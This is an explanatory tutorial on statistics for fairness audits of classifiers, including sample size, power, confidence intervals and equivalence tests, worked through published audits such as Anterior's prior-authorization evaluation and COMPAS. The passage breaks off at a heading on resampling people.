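*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) explains how to calculate in advance the number of people an audit needs. The calculation compares the true gap between groups with the chance variation in the measured gap.

For one person, the variance of a right-or-wrong result is a(1 − a), where a is the true accuracy. That is 0.1875 at 75% accuracy and 0.09 at 90%. Let n be the number of people in the small group, and suppose the large group has r times as many. The standard deviation of the measured gap is then

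√(0.1875 / n + 0.09 / (r × n))

In large samples, the measured gap roughly follows a normal distribution centred on the true gap. A two-sided test at the 0.05 level declares a gap significant if it is more than 1.96 standard deviations from zero. A normal variable falls more than 0.84 standard deviations below its mean 20% of the time. For 80% power, the true gap therefore has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard deviations from zero. Setting the gap equal to 2.80 standard deviations and solving for n gives

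n = 2.80² × (a₁(1 − a₁) + a₂(1 − a₂) / r) / gap²

where a₁ is the true accuracy in the small group and a₂ the true accuracy in the large one. At a threshold of 0.005, 1.96 becomes 2.81 and 2.80 becomes 3.65.

The largest group in the example audit has 20 times as many people as the smallest. If the auditor keeps that ratio, the formula gives 67 people in the small group at the 0.05 level and 114 at the 0.005 level, instead of 12. Once the large group is much bigger than the small one, its size has little effect on these numbers, as the table shows.

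| Size of the large group | Small group needed at 0.05 | Small group needed at 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the small group | 97 | 165 |
| 240 | 76 | 143 |
| 20 times the small group | 67 | 114 |
| Unlimited | 66 | 111 |

When one group has 12 people and the other has 240, the smaller group accounts for 98% of the variance of the measured accuracy gap. Testing more people from the larger group can therefore reduce that variance by at most 2%.

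The formula squares the gap, so smaller gaps need far larger samples. Detecting a true accuracy of 85% against 90% would take 415 people in the small group, six times as many as for the 15-point gap. Singh and colleagues also let the auditor set a tolerance margin, the largest gap the auditor considers unimportant, and test whether the true gap exceeds it. The auditor then subtracts the margin from the gap before squaring, so showing that a 15-point gap exceeds a 5-point margin takes 151 people in the small group instead of 67.

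*Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* explains that power rises with sample size and then levels off. For the 15-point gap, doubling the small group from 67 to 134 people would raise power from 80% to 98%, and any further increase in group size could add at most 2 points.

Singh and colleagues call the results rough approximations, and they are especially rough for tiny groups. For the actual groups of 12 and 240, the normal approximation gives a power of 22%, compared with 35% from the binomial calculation. An auditor can use the formula to plan a larger sample but should use the binomial calculation to find what a group of 12 can detect. The formula also requires a guess at each group's accuracy, which can come from the training data, an earlier audit or a small pilot study.

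### Choosing how many people to test in each group

If every test costs the same, the cheapest design makes the number of people sampled from each group proportional to the standard deviation of that group's results (Neyman allocation). The standard deviation of a single result is 0.30 at 90% accuracy and 0.43 at 75%, so 59% of the people should come from the less accurate group. For 80% power at the 0.05 level, the auditor needs 188 people, with 111 from the small, less accurate group and 77 from the large one. An equal split is simpler and needs only six more people, for a total of 194.

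Sampling without regard to group requires testing many more people. If the small group makes up one in 21 of the people in the two groups, the auditor has to test 1,407 randomly chosen people to get 67 from it. Deliberately recruiting members of the small group cuts the total by almost 90%.

In *Beyond “Biased or Not”*, a study of software that predicts students' results, Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2026) warn that collecting more data on marginalised students can mean more surveillance and less privacy. They suggest using the bootstrap when an auditor cannot collect more data. The bootstrap can help show how uncertain an estimate is, but it cannot make up for the low power, because resampling the same 12 people adds no information about anyone else.

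### Rare outcomes

For a false negative rate, the formula gives the number of people with the condition, and the auditor has to divide that number by the condition's prevalence to get the size of the group.

Suppose the true false negative rate is 30% in one group and 15% in another. With equal group sizes, an audit needs 118 people with the condition in each group to detect this difference. If 10% of people have the condition, the audit must test about 1,180 people per group. In Singh and colleagues' example of a model that predicts income, detecting a gap in the true positive rate took 1.6 times as many people as detecting a gap in selection rates.

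This problem affects medical software already on the market. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 validation studies of 252 radiology products. Only 77 of the studies gave both the number of patients and the software's performance for groups defined by sex, age or race, and only 8 did so for race or ethnicity. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* looked at products approved by Japan's regulator and found none that gave performance by age, sex or ethnicity.

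A classifier can perform well overall and still perform badly on a small group. As Walston and colleagues point out, software that finds 84% of all cases could find as few as 66% of the cases in women if women make up 47% of all cases. It could find none of the cases in a group that makes up 14% of the total. In the example audit, a classifier could be 97% accurate overall and wrong about everyone in the smallest race group.

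Walston and colleagues then asked whether published studies of tuberculosis software had enough patients to compare the sexes. They judged 14 of 21 datasets (67%) likely to be underpowered. Their supplement describes the method as a Wilson confidence interval, but they used a sample-size formula for two proportions, much like the one above. They calculated that a study would need about 140 tuberculosis patients of each sex for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 95% and 85% in sensitivity, the share of tuberculosis cases the software finds. If 10% of patients have the disease, the study would need 1,399 patients of each sex in total.

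The total number of patients can be a poor guide to power. One of the datasets had 5,887 patients, but only about 0.3% had tuberculosis. At that prevalence, the study would have needed more than 51,000 patients of each sex. Another dataset had only 929 patients, but 52% had tuberculosis, and it met the sample size requirement.

The 67% figure depends on choosing a 10-point difference. For a 5-point difference centred on the same 90% sensitivity, the formula requires about 563 tuberculosis patients of each sex, and only two of the 21 datasets are large enough. Walston and colleagues chose tuberculosis for convenience and present the calculation as an illustration, so the figure may not apply to other kinds of medical software.

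### Intersectional groups

In the example audit, the smallest race group makes up 3% of the test set. If that group were spread evenly over the 24 combinations of sex, education and age, each combination within it would make up 0.125% of the test set. A random sample would need about 53,600 people to include 67 from a given one of these subgroups.

Even an auditor who could recruit directly from all 120 subgroups would need 8,040 people to have 67 in each, and a Bonferroni correction for 120 comparisons would more than double that number. Singh and colleagues leave open how an audit could reduce the required sample sizes by sharing information across groups.

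In *Zero-shot multimodal pain estimation via synthetic pain simulation and domain-invariant learning*, El Othmani and Naouali (2026) found no significant differences between demographic groups in how well their system estimated pain from recordings. They report power of about 80% for the largest groups but only 58% to 65% for the smallest, which had 16 to 36 samples. They warn that they could have missed disparities in the smallest groups, and that combinations such as elderly African American women would need larger test sets. The power figures are probably too high, because the 300 test samples came from a database of 25 people and so are not independent.

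### An audit with twelve clips in one group

A test can detect little when few cases count toward an error rate, as in the TikTok audit by Subasi and Chudziak, which compared languages rather than demographic groups. Of the 74 clips in an unidentified language, only the 12 safe ones could be false positives. The classifier wrongly flagged 2 of them, compared with 4 of 46 safe English clips.

The false positive rate was 16.7% for the unidentified clips and 8.7% for the English ones. Subasi and Chudziak counted a gap as real only if it was at least 5 points and statistically significant. This 8-point gap was large enough but not significant (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.59). They calculated that the test would reach 80% power only if the actual false positive rate for the unidentified clips was about 45% to 50%, roughly 36 to 41 points above the English rate. The classifier could wrongly flag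 safe clips in this group three times as often as safe English clips, and the audit would probably not detect the difference.

The comparison between Vietnamese and English had more clips, but it also had low power. With 142 safe Vietnamese clips and 46 English ones, the Vietnamese false positive rate would have had to be about 27% to 30% for the test to have 80% power, but the observed rate was 9.9%.

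Subasi and Chudziak found their significant difference at an earlier stage, where the limit of 64 word fragments cuts more text from Vietnamese clips than from English ones. The extracted texts were about equally long, but the software splits Vietnamese into 6.9% more fragments per character. The test had more power at this stage because every clip, safe or not, has a measurable share of text that survives the cut.

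This shows that the classifier receives less of the text in a typical Vietnamese clip, but not that it makes more mistakes on those clips. Subasi and Chudziak did not retrain it with a higher limit, so they could not tell whether the lost text affects accuracy. The classifier may work well without the text, or it may make extra errors that the audit was too small to detect.

Another of their experiments makes the harmless explanation somewhat more plausible. When they removed all the speech or all the on-screen text, no group's error rate changed by more than about two points. But this experiment used the same small groups, so it is weak evidence too. The earlier finding also has little bearing on the 8-point gap, because it compares Vietnamese with English, while the gap is between English and clips in an unidentified language.

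### Power calculated from the observed gap

Subasi and Chudziak also report a power of about 11% for their comparison of 12 and 46 clips. That is the probability of a significant result if the true false positive rates equal the observed ones. Statisticians call this observed power, and many have warned against using it.

Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, found articles in 19 journals that recommended power calculations for interpreting non-significant results. They showed that observed power, which assumes that the true gap equals the measured gap, adds nothing because the p-value already determines it. At a p-value of 0.05, the measured gap is 1.96 standard errors from zero, which is the threshold for significance. If the true gap is the same size, a repeat of the study has a 50% chance of exceeding that threshold, so observed power is 50%. Larger p-values always give lower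 observed power. The table shows the values for a two-sided z test at the 0.05 level.

| p-value | Measured gap in standard deviations | Observed power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.96 | 50% |
| 0.125 | 1.53 | 34% |
| 0.25 | 1.15 | 21% |
| 0.59 | 0.54 | 8% |
| 1.00 | 0 | 5% |

The example audit had a p-value of 0.125, which corresponds to an observed power of 34%. The exact calculation, which took the observed accuracies of 75% and 90% as the true ones, gave 35%. The match is not perfect for Fisher's test, because its p-values move in jumps. An auditor who cited this low power as a separate reason to distrust the non-significant result would be repeating information already in the p-value.

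Observed power can also lead to the wrong conclusion. Suppose two audits give p-values of 0.06 and 0.60, with observed powers of 47% and 8%. The first audit is stronger evidence against equal accuracy because its p-value is smaller. Someone who treats observed power as a measure of the test's quality would conclude the opposite, that the first audit is better evidence of equal accuracy because a more powerful test found no significant gap.

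Schmidt (2025), in *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis*, gives an example from medicine. Two estimates of how a treatment changes the rate of an event both have a p-value of 0.71 and an observed power of 7%. One is compatible with anything from a 61% reduction to a 91% increase, and the other with a change of at most 1% in either direction. Observed power therefore doesn't distinguish the first study, which is too imprecise to be useful, from the second, which almost rules out an effect that matters.

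Unlike observed power, power for a gap fixed in advance does not depend on the audit's results. Suppose a regulator decided before the audit that a 15-point gap would matter. The power to detect it is 35%, however many of the 12 people in the small group the classifier gets right. If the classifier had been right for 11 of them, observed power would have been only 1%, although the test would have been no weaker. Power for the 15-point gap also gives the regulator information that the p-value does not. The test would give a non-significant result 65% of the time with a 15-point gap and 97% of the time with no gap, so a non-significant result does little to distinguish between the two.

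The regulator can also do this calculation after the audit, as long as the 15-point difference does not come from the audit's results. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) notes that criticism of observed power does not apply to every power analysis done after data collection. Schmidt accepts calculating power for a meaningful difference to help plan future studies, but prefers confidence intervals for interpreting a finished one.

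Hoenig and Heisey also warn against using power to rule out large gaps. In one of their examples, the estimate is 2 and its standard error is 1.03, so the result just misses significance. The data fit a true value of 4 as well as they fit zero, because both are 2 away from the estimate, even though the test had a 97% chance of detecting a true value of 4. Similarly, the 36 to 41 points in the TikTok audit describe how weak the test was and do not set an upper limit on the true gap.

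### Why significant gaps in small groups are exaggerated

To measure how large chance gaps can be, Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi simulated 1,000 students, of whom 10 belonged to a small group. The classifier had a 10% chance of being wrong about each student, whatever their group. They repeated the simulation 100 times, each time subtracting the false positive rate of the other 990 students from that of the small group. The middle 90% of the differences ran from −11.5 to 18.8 percentage points.

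Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi began with groups of 10 because some studies of bias in education use that as their minimum group size. In their simulation, 30% of the students had a true answer of yes, so only about 7 of the 10 counted toward the false positive rate. The classifier seems to favour the small group by about 10 percentage points if there are no false positives among the 7, and to disadvantage it by nearly 19 if there are two.

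They found similar variation in the AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person whose true answer is yes than to one whose true answer is no. In one setting, 10% of students had a true answer of yes, so the small group had only one such student. The middle 90% of the AUC differences ran from −0.56 to 0.40. When the share was 40%, the range narrowed to −0.23 to 0.29.

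A significance test screens out most of these chance gaps, but the measured gaps that pass it tend to be too large. In the example audit, the measured gap must be at least 23 points to be significant at the 0.05 level. If the true gap is 15 points, the test can detect it only in samples where chance has raised the measured gap to 23 points or more. The table gives the average measured gap among significant results, with the largest group's errors still fixed at 24.

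| True gap | Chance of a significant result | Average measured gap when significant |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 9% | 26 points |
| 15 points | 35% | 29 points |
| 30 points | 77% | 35 points |

A significant result therefore looks much the same whether the true gap is 5 points or 15. The Bonferroni correction makes the exaggeration worse, because significance then requires at least 6 errors among the 12 people. With the correction, if the true gap is 15 points, the average gap among significant results is 43 points.

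The measured gap is still correct on average across all samples. The exaggeration comes from looking only at significant results, as auditors do when they publish or act on those alone. Larger groups reduce the exaggeration. With 67 people in the smallest group and the same 240 in the largest, the test detects the 15-point gap 82% of the time, and the average significant gap is 17 points.

An auditor who finds a significant gap in a group of 12 should therefore not use the measured size of the gap to decide how far to adjust the classifier. Testing new people from the group gives a better estimate, provided the auditor reports the new result whether or not it is significant. Pooling the new results with those from the original 12 would keep part of the exaggeration in the estimate.

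## What a non-significant gap does and does not show

In the example audit, the 15-point accuracy gap between the largest and smallest race groups is not significant. A developer can correctly report this, but it doesn't show that the classifier works equally well for both groups.

To reach that conclusion, the developer must also assume that the test would have given a significant result if the classifier were noticeably less accurate for one group. With only 12 people in the smallest group, that assumption is false, because the test misses a true gap of 15 points about 65% of the time.

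### Absence of evidence

*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes the same mistake in medicine. Doctors often call a trial "negative" when it finds no significant difference between treatments, which wrongly implies that the trial has shown there is none.

One of their examples is a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding, which had 100 patients although a calculation had suggested that 1,800 were needed. If the treatments had differed by as much as the researchers considered worthwhile, the trial would have had a 5% chance of a significant result. A test at the 0.05 level can give a significant result just as often when there is no difference. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval included differences of up to 20 percentage points in the cure rate.

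Mistaking a non-significant result for evidence of no effect can lead to avoidable deaths. Only 5 of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack found a significant benefit, but the combined results showed that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%. Altman and Bland attribute the long delay before doctors appreciated the value of streptokinase, the main drug in these trials, to the many non-significant results.

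Thirty years later the mistake is still common. For *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) read 599 psychology articles that discussed a non-significant finding. They estimate that 76% to 85% of such articles treat the finding as showing no effect, and that only 4% to 8% explicitly mention that the study might have missed a real effect. The first estimate is somewhat high, because they counted softer wording such as "the groups were similar" and, if an article had several relevant statements, usually chose the most revealing one. But none of the articles specified the smallest effect that would have mattered, so nobody can tell whether the studies were large enough to find it.

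Statisticians disagree about the remedy, though both sides agree that the developer's inference is wrong. According to *Statistical significance and its critics*, Amrhein and colleagues considered the mistake serious enough to justify retiring the concept of statistical significance in a 2019 Nature editorial. The paper argues that explaining the mistake would be better, because a rule that accepted the null hypothesis after every non-significant result would itself have a high error rate.

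### When a non-significant result is informative

A non-significant result is good evidence against a gap that the test would almost certainly have detected. If both race groups had 240 people, Fisher's test would detect a true gap of 15 points about 99% of the time, so a non-significant result would be strong evidence against a gap that large. It would be weak evidence against a gap of 5 points, which the test would detect only about a third of the time.

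In the actual audit, the non-significant result is weak evidence for a gap. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, recommends using likelihood ratios to compare a null hypothesis with a specific alternative. If we treat the largest group's 90% accuracy as exact, the probability that the small group gets 9 correct predictions out of 12 is 8.5% with no gap (true accuracy of 90%) and 25.8% with a 15-point gap (true accuracy of 75%). The observed result is therefore about three times as probable with the 15-point gap as without it.

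A ratio of 3 is weak evidence. Halsey cites a proposal to treat a ratio of 8 as moderately strong evidence and 32 as strong. If the classifier got 11 out of 12 correct in the small group, the ratio would be about 3 in favour of equal accuracy over a 15-point gap, and with 12 out of 12 it would be about 9. So only a perfect score would be moderately strong evidence for equal accuracy.

### A confidence interval for the gap

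A likelihood ratio compares two possible gaps, while a confidence interval summarizes tests of every possible gap. Greenland and colleagues explain that an auditor can test any hypothetical gap, not just zero. The 95% confidence interval contains the gaps that a test at the 0.05 level would not reject. If auditors repeatedly drew new samples and recalculated the interval, it would contain the true gap about 95% of the time.

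The simplest formula, the Wald interval, is the measured gap plus or minus 1.96 times its estimated standard deviation. For the example audit this gives −10 to 40 points, where a positive gap means lower accuracy in the smallest group. The formula works badly in small samples. If the classifier had been right for all 12 people in the smallest group, the estimated variance of that group's accuracy would be zero, and the interval would run from −14 to −6 points. An auditor would wrongly conclude that the classifier definitely favours the smallest group.

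*Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2011) reports that in small samples, 95% Wald intervals usually contain the true difference only 92% to 94% of the time, and less often when a proportion is close to 0% or 100%. Unequal group sizes make this worse. The Wald method generally needs about 100 people in each group.

Newcombe's method is more reliable. It starts with a Wilson interval for each group's accuracy. For a group of n people with measured accuracy p, and with z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

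centre = (p + z² / 2n) / (1 + z² / n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p) / n + z² / 4n²) / (1 + z² / n)

| | Smallest group | Largest group |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 9 of 12 | 216 of 240 |
| Measured accuracy | 75.0% | 90.0% |
| Centre | 68.9% | 89.4% |
| Half-width | 22.2 points | 3.8 points |
| Wilson interval | 46.8% to 91.1% | 85.6% to 93.2% |

The formula moves the interval's centre towards 50%, most strongly in small groups. The interval for the group of 12 therefore extends 28.2 points below the measured accuracy and 16.1 points above it.

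Newcombe's method then combines the two intervals. The true gap is larger than the measured 15 points if the small group's true accuracy is lower than measured or the large group's is higher. The Wilson intervals allow 28.2 points for the first and 3.2 for the second. Adding these would be too pessimistic, because both errors are unlikely to be extreme at once, so the method takes the square root of the sum of their squares:

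upper end = 15 + √(28.2² + 3.2²) = 43.4 points

For the lower end, the small group's accuracy can be 16.1 points higher than measured and the large group's 4.4 points lower:

lower end = 15 − √(16.1² + 4.4²) = −1.7 points

The audit is therefore compatible with anything from a 2-point advantage for the smallest group to a 43-point disadvantage. Fagerland and colleagues consider Newcombe's interval acceptable with 40 or more people in each group. For smaller groups, they found that an exact method by Agresti and Min generally works better, but it requires special software.

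A high p-value can accompany a wide interval. If the classifier had been right for 11 of the 12 people, its accuracy would have been 92% in the small group and 90% in the large one. Fisher's test would give a p-value of 1.00, the highest possible, but the 95% interval for the gap would run from −10 to 26 points. The developer could not use that p-value to rule out a 20-point gap.

A test and a confidence interval can also give conflicting results about whether a gap is zero if they use different methods. In a trial described by Fagerland and colleagues, 7 of 34 children survived cardiac arrest on a standard dose of epinephrine and 1 of 34 on a high dose. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.054, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, while Newcombe's interval for the difference in survival runs from 2 to 34 percentage points and excludes zero. The p-value of 0.054 is therefore a poor reason to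 call the doses equally good.

### Why overlapping intervals do not show equality

Audits often give a confidence interval for each group's accuracy, and readers check whether the intervals overlap. In the example audit, the intervals overlap between 85.6% and 91.1%. But two groups' intervals can overlap even when the gap in accuracy is significant.

Suppose the classifier had been right for only 8 of the 12 people in the small group. That group's interval would be 39.1% to 86.2%, which would still overlap the large group's interval of 85.6% to 93.2%. Yet Fisher's test would give a p-value of 0.032, and Newcombe's interval for the gap would run from 3 to 51 points.

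Wang explains why two groups' 95% confidence intervals can overlap even when the gap between their accuracies is significant. Simple symmetrical intervals overlap until the gap exceeds 1.96 × (s₁ + s₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the groups' measured accuracies. The gap becomes significant once it exceeds 1.96 × √(s₁² + s₂²), which is always smaller. If the standard deviations are equal, two 95% intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006.

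Researchers make this mistake too. In a survey reviewed by Lytsy and colleagues, 473 published authors in psychology, neuroscience and medicine judged significance from pictures of two intervals, and their answers showed the overlap fallacy. *Performance of Cloud-Hosted Large Vision-Language Models on the Japanese National Examination* avoids the fallacy. It gives Wilson intervals for each model's accuracy, warns readers not to use their overlap to compare models, and calculates Newcombe intervals for differences between sets of questions.

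### Testing for equality within a margin

No finite sample can show that a gap is exactly zero, but a large enough sample can show that it is too small to matter. The auditor first has to set a tolerance margin. An equivalence test then reverses the usual hypotheses, so its null hypothesis is that the gap is at least as large as the margin.

With a margin of 10 points, the auditor has to reject two null hypotheses: that the classifier is at least 10 points less accurate for the small group, and that it is at least 10 points more accurate. The auditor runs a one-sided test of each at the 0.05 level, a procedure known as two one-sided tests. If both tests are significant, the auditor concludes that the true gap is less than 10 points in either direction. No correction for two tests is necessary, because at most one of the null hypotheses can be true and the auditor has to reject both.

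A confidence interval gives the same answer in one step. Each test allows a 5% error at one end, so the matching interval is the 90% interval, as Halsey notes. There are three possible verdicts:

- If the whole interval lies within the margin, the groups are acceptably equal.
- If the whole interval lies beyond the margin, the groups differ by more than the margin.
- If the interval crosses the margin, the result is inconclusive.

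The table compares several invented results with the largest group's 216 correct out of 240, using Newcombe's method and a margin of 10 points.

| Correct in the other group | Measured gap | 90% interval for the gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 12 | 15 points | 0 to 39 points | Inconclusive |
| 11 of 12 | −2 points | −9 to 20 points | Inconclusive |
| 210 of 240 | 2.5 points | −2 to 7 points | Acceptably equal |
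| 168 of 240 | 20 points | 14 to 26 points | Differ by more than the margin |

An ordinary test would give a non-significant result in each of the first three rows, but only the third row is good evidence that accuracy is about equal across the groups.

An auditor who only wants to know whether the small group is worse off can use a non-inferiority test, which is one half of an equivalence test. The classifier passes if the upper end of the 90% interval for the accuracy gap is below the margin. If it is right about everyone in a group of 12, the interval runs from −14 to 9 points. With a 10-point margin, the classifier then passes the non-inferiority test but fails the equivalence test, because it might be more than 10 points more accurate for the small group. With a 5-point margin, no result in a group of 12 could pass either test.

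Demonstrating equivalence takes a lot of data. If the true accuracy is 90% in both groups, an audit needs about 620 people in each group for an 80% chance of showing that the accuracies differ by less than 5 points. A developer who has to demonstrate equivalence therefore has no incentive to test only a few people.

### The Anterior evaluation

US health insurers often require prior authorization, meaning they must approve a treatment before they will cover it. The company Anterior makes software that reads a patient's records and recommends either approving the request or escalating it to a human reviewer. Three of its staff, Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane, evaluated the software for bias in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026).

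The researchers compared the software's recommendations with nurses' decisions in 7,166 cases and counted each disagreement as an error. They set a margin of 5 percentage points in advance and calculated 95% Wald intervals for the gaps. The last column shows the smallest whole-number margin that would contain each interval.

| Groups compared | Cases | Error rates | 95% interval for the gap | Smallest margin |
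|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 6,505 | 5.8% and 6.3% | −1.7 to 0.7 points | 2 points |
| Aged 22–50 and 51 or older | 6,786 | 5.8% and 6.3% | −1.7 to 0.7 points | 2 points |
| Lower and higher economic status | 1,929 | 5.9% and 5.7% | −2.6 to 2.8 points | 3 points |
| Non-white and white | 920 | 6.7% and 7.3% | −4.8 to 3.7 points | 5 points |

None of the gaps is significant. The results for sex and age are still informative, because their intervals exclude any gap of 2 points or more. The result for race is harder to interpret. The paper's table marks its interval as inside the margin, which by the evaluation's own rule means there is no meaningful disparity, but the abstract calls the evidence inconclusive.

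The contradiction comes from a second rule. Selvaraj and colleagues also calculated each test's power to detect a 5-point gap, and treated results with less than 80% power as inconclusive. For race the power was 51%. But if the interval already excludes gaps larger than the margin, low power doesn't make the result inconclusive. Replacing the Wald interval with Newcombe's leads to the same conclusion. The published figures are consistent with 11 errors in 164 non-white cases and 55 in 756 white cases, for which Newcombe's interval is −4.2 to 4.6 points, also inside the margin.

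The adjusted estimates give a better reason to call the result inconclusive. The cases fell under 27 medical guidelines, some of which produced more errors than others. When Selvaraj and colleagues adjusted for the guideline and one other characteristic at a time, the intervals for race were −4.7 to 5.5, −5.0 to 5.7 and −5.8 to 4.7 points, all of which cross the margin. However, the usual equivalence test uses 90% intervals, and narrowing these three to 90% would put them all just inside the margin.

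The data on race were also limited. The records stated the patient's race in only 13% of cases, and the software may perform differently in the other 87%. Selvaraj and colleagues had to combine all non-white patients, so better results for one group could hide a gap for another. Their cautious conclusion is therefore right, although their interval rule would have allowed one more favorable to their employer.

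The evaluation also combines two kinds of error with different consequences. In 230 cases the software recommended approval when the nurse did not, and in 203 it escalated a request that the nurse would have approved. Only the second kind delays a patient's treatment. The published comparisons between groups give only the total, so opposite gaps in the two kinds of error could cancel out.

### Who sets the margin

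Anterior chose its own margin of 5 points, which Selvaraj and colleagues describe as the smallest difference considered material in prior authorization, but they don't say who considers it so or why. The software's overall error rate is about 6%, so a group could have an error rate of nearly 11%, almost twice as high, and still be within the margin. The race result looks much less reassuring as a ratio, because the same counts are compatible with a non-white error rate anywhere from about half to 1.7 times the white rate.

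A margin in percentage points can be far too lax when errors are rare. In police face recognition, false match rates of 0.04% for white subjects and 4.0% for Asian subjects would fall within a 5-point margin, even though one rate is a hundred times the other. For rare errors, a limit on the ratio of the two rates makes more sense.

An auditor can also set a margin on the wrong measure. The accuracy gap between Black and white defendants in the COMPAS data is 3.2 points, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.2. The gap is significantly different from zero, but the groups would still pass an equivalence test on accuracy with a margin of 6 points. Their false positive rates, however, differ by 21 points. An auditor needs a separate margin for each kind of error that harms people.

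It also matters when the margin is chosen. Anterior's unadjusted interval for race falls within the 5-point margin by less than 0.2 points, so a margin of 4.5 would have changed the result. Selvaraj and colleagues fixed their margin beforehand, but a developer who chose it after seeing the interval could make it wide enough for almost any classifier to pass. A regulator should therefore set the margin, after hearing from the people who would bear the errors, because it determines how much worse their service may be.

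### Proving a violation

A tolerance margin can also protect the developer. In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, the null hypothesis is that the gap lies within the tolerance, and the auditor has to show that it does not. This suits a regulator who needs strong evidence before imposing a penalty. The test compares the fit of the best-fitting gap within the tolerance with that of the best-fitting gap of any size. In large samples, the chance of wrongly declaring a violation is 5% if the true gap is exactly at the tolerance, and close to zero if the true gap is well below the tolerance.

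The paper also offers more sensitive tests for screening, where missing a violation is worse than raising a false alarm. In one simulation, half of 26 groups exceeded the tolerance. The strict test found 19% of these violations, and on average 4% of its flags were false. The most sensitive screening test found 58%, and on average 16% of its flags were false. But when every group was exactly at the tolerance, that screening test wrongly flagged at least one group in 90% of audits, so its flags are only a reason to investigate.

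The researchers applied the strict test to the precision of COMPAS, which is the share of people with a higher-risk score who did reoffend. Precision was 63.0% for Black defendants and 59.1% for white defendants, a gap of 3.8 points. The lower bound for the gap at the 90% level was 2.5 points, so the gap counted as a violation with a tolerance of 1 point but not with a tolerance of 3 points.

That bound is too high because the calculation treats the white defendants' 59.1% as exact, although it comes from only 854 people. The paper's theory requires the sampling error in this reference figure to be negligible, but here it is larger than the error in the figure for Black defendants. Including both errors, with the usual normal approximation, lowers the bound to about 1.3 points at the 90% level and 0.6 at the 95% level. The bound then exceeds the 1-point tolerance only at the 90% level, whereas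 the paper reports a violation at both.

An audit that finds no violation at a tolerance of 3 points doesn't show that COMPAS meets the standard. Claiming that it does would repeat the original mistake, because the null hypothesis is now that the gap is acceptable, and failing to reject it doesn't prove it. To certify compliance, the auditor would have to reverse the hypotheses, and according to the paper, a powerful screening test for that version is still difficult to build. An ordinary equivalence test gives a 90% interval of about 0.6 to 7.1 points for the precision gap. The interval includes values above and below 3 points, so the data establish neither a violation nor compliance.

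## Repeated records and confounded groups

The tests so far treat every record as an independent draw, and they don't adjust for other differences between the groups. An auditor who overlooks either point can calculate a p-value correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

### Five photographs of the same person

Suppose the classifier in the example audit works on photographs, the auditor has five of each person, and the classifier is either right about all five or wrong about all five. It is then wrong about 15 of 60 photographs in the smallest race group and 120 of 1,200 in the largest. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.001 for the photographs, compared with 0.125 for the people. The extra photographs add no information about the accuracy gap, because they only repeat each person's result.

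The p-value is wrong because Fisher's test assumes that, under the null hypothesis, the 135 errors could fall on any 135 of the 1,260 photographs, but here they can only fall in sets of five.

Sudha and Murali (2026) withdrew one of their own arguments for a similar reason in *GRAPHOS re-examined*. They had reasoned that a dyslexia screening test that misses 55% of affected children would miss only 17% after three annual rounds, because 0.55³ is 0.17. But a child whose results look typical one year will tend to look typical the next, so the rounds are not independent.

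Most real cases lie between full dependence and none. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the results for two records of the same person. It is 0 if the results are independent and 1 if they always agree. If each result has variance σ², the sum of m results for one person has variance

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²

With independent results, only the first term would remain. The ratio of the two variances is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which *GYROval* (2026) calls the design effect and attributes to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Dividing the number of records by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent records that would be equally informative. For 60 photographs of 12 people:

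| Correlation within a person | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard deviation if true accuracy is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 60 | 3.9 points |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 43 | 4.6 points |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 20 | 6.7 points |
| 1 | 5.0 | 12 | 8.7 points |

Taking more photographs of the same people soon adds little information. With a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size for 12 people stays below 24 however many photographs the auditor takes. The formula assumes the same number of records for everyone. If a few people supply most of the records, the design effect is larger than the formula gives for the average number of records per person.

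### Thousands of prompts from a few templates

Audits of language models often have this problem, because a handful of templates can produce thousands of prompts. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) collected 19,800 classifications from 11 models, all based on 15 pairs of scenarios. Six pairs showed almost no bias in any model, and the other nine accounted for all the differences. Thousands more runs on the same 15 pairs would show very precisely how the models treat those scenarios, but would reveal little about how they treat other emergencies.

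Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, measured the error that comes from relying on one template. They scored how often eight language models endorsed stereotypes, using 200 statements and 360 templates. Estimates based on 200 responses from a single template differed from the full-set score by 10.6 percentage points on average. When the 200 responses came from random combinations of template and statement, the average error was 1.9 points.

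Correcting for repeated records can also change which effects are significant. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) combined 2,700 invented user biographies with 116 political questions and estimated how each attribute in a biography shifted the models' answers. Each model gave roughly 300,000 answers. Accounting for the repeated questions and biographies multiplied the effects' standard errors by a median of 2.8, which is equivalent to having about an eighth as many independent answers. Of 176 estimated effects, 28 lost significance, including 18 effects of race.

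### Resampling people

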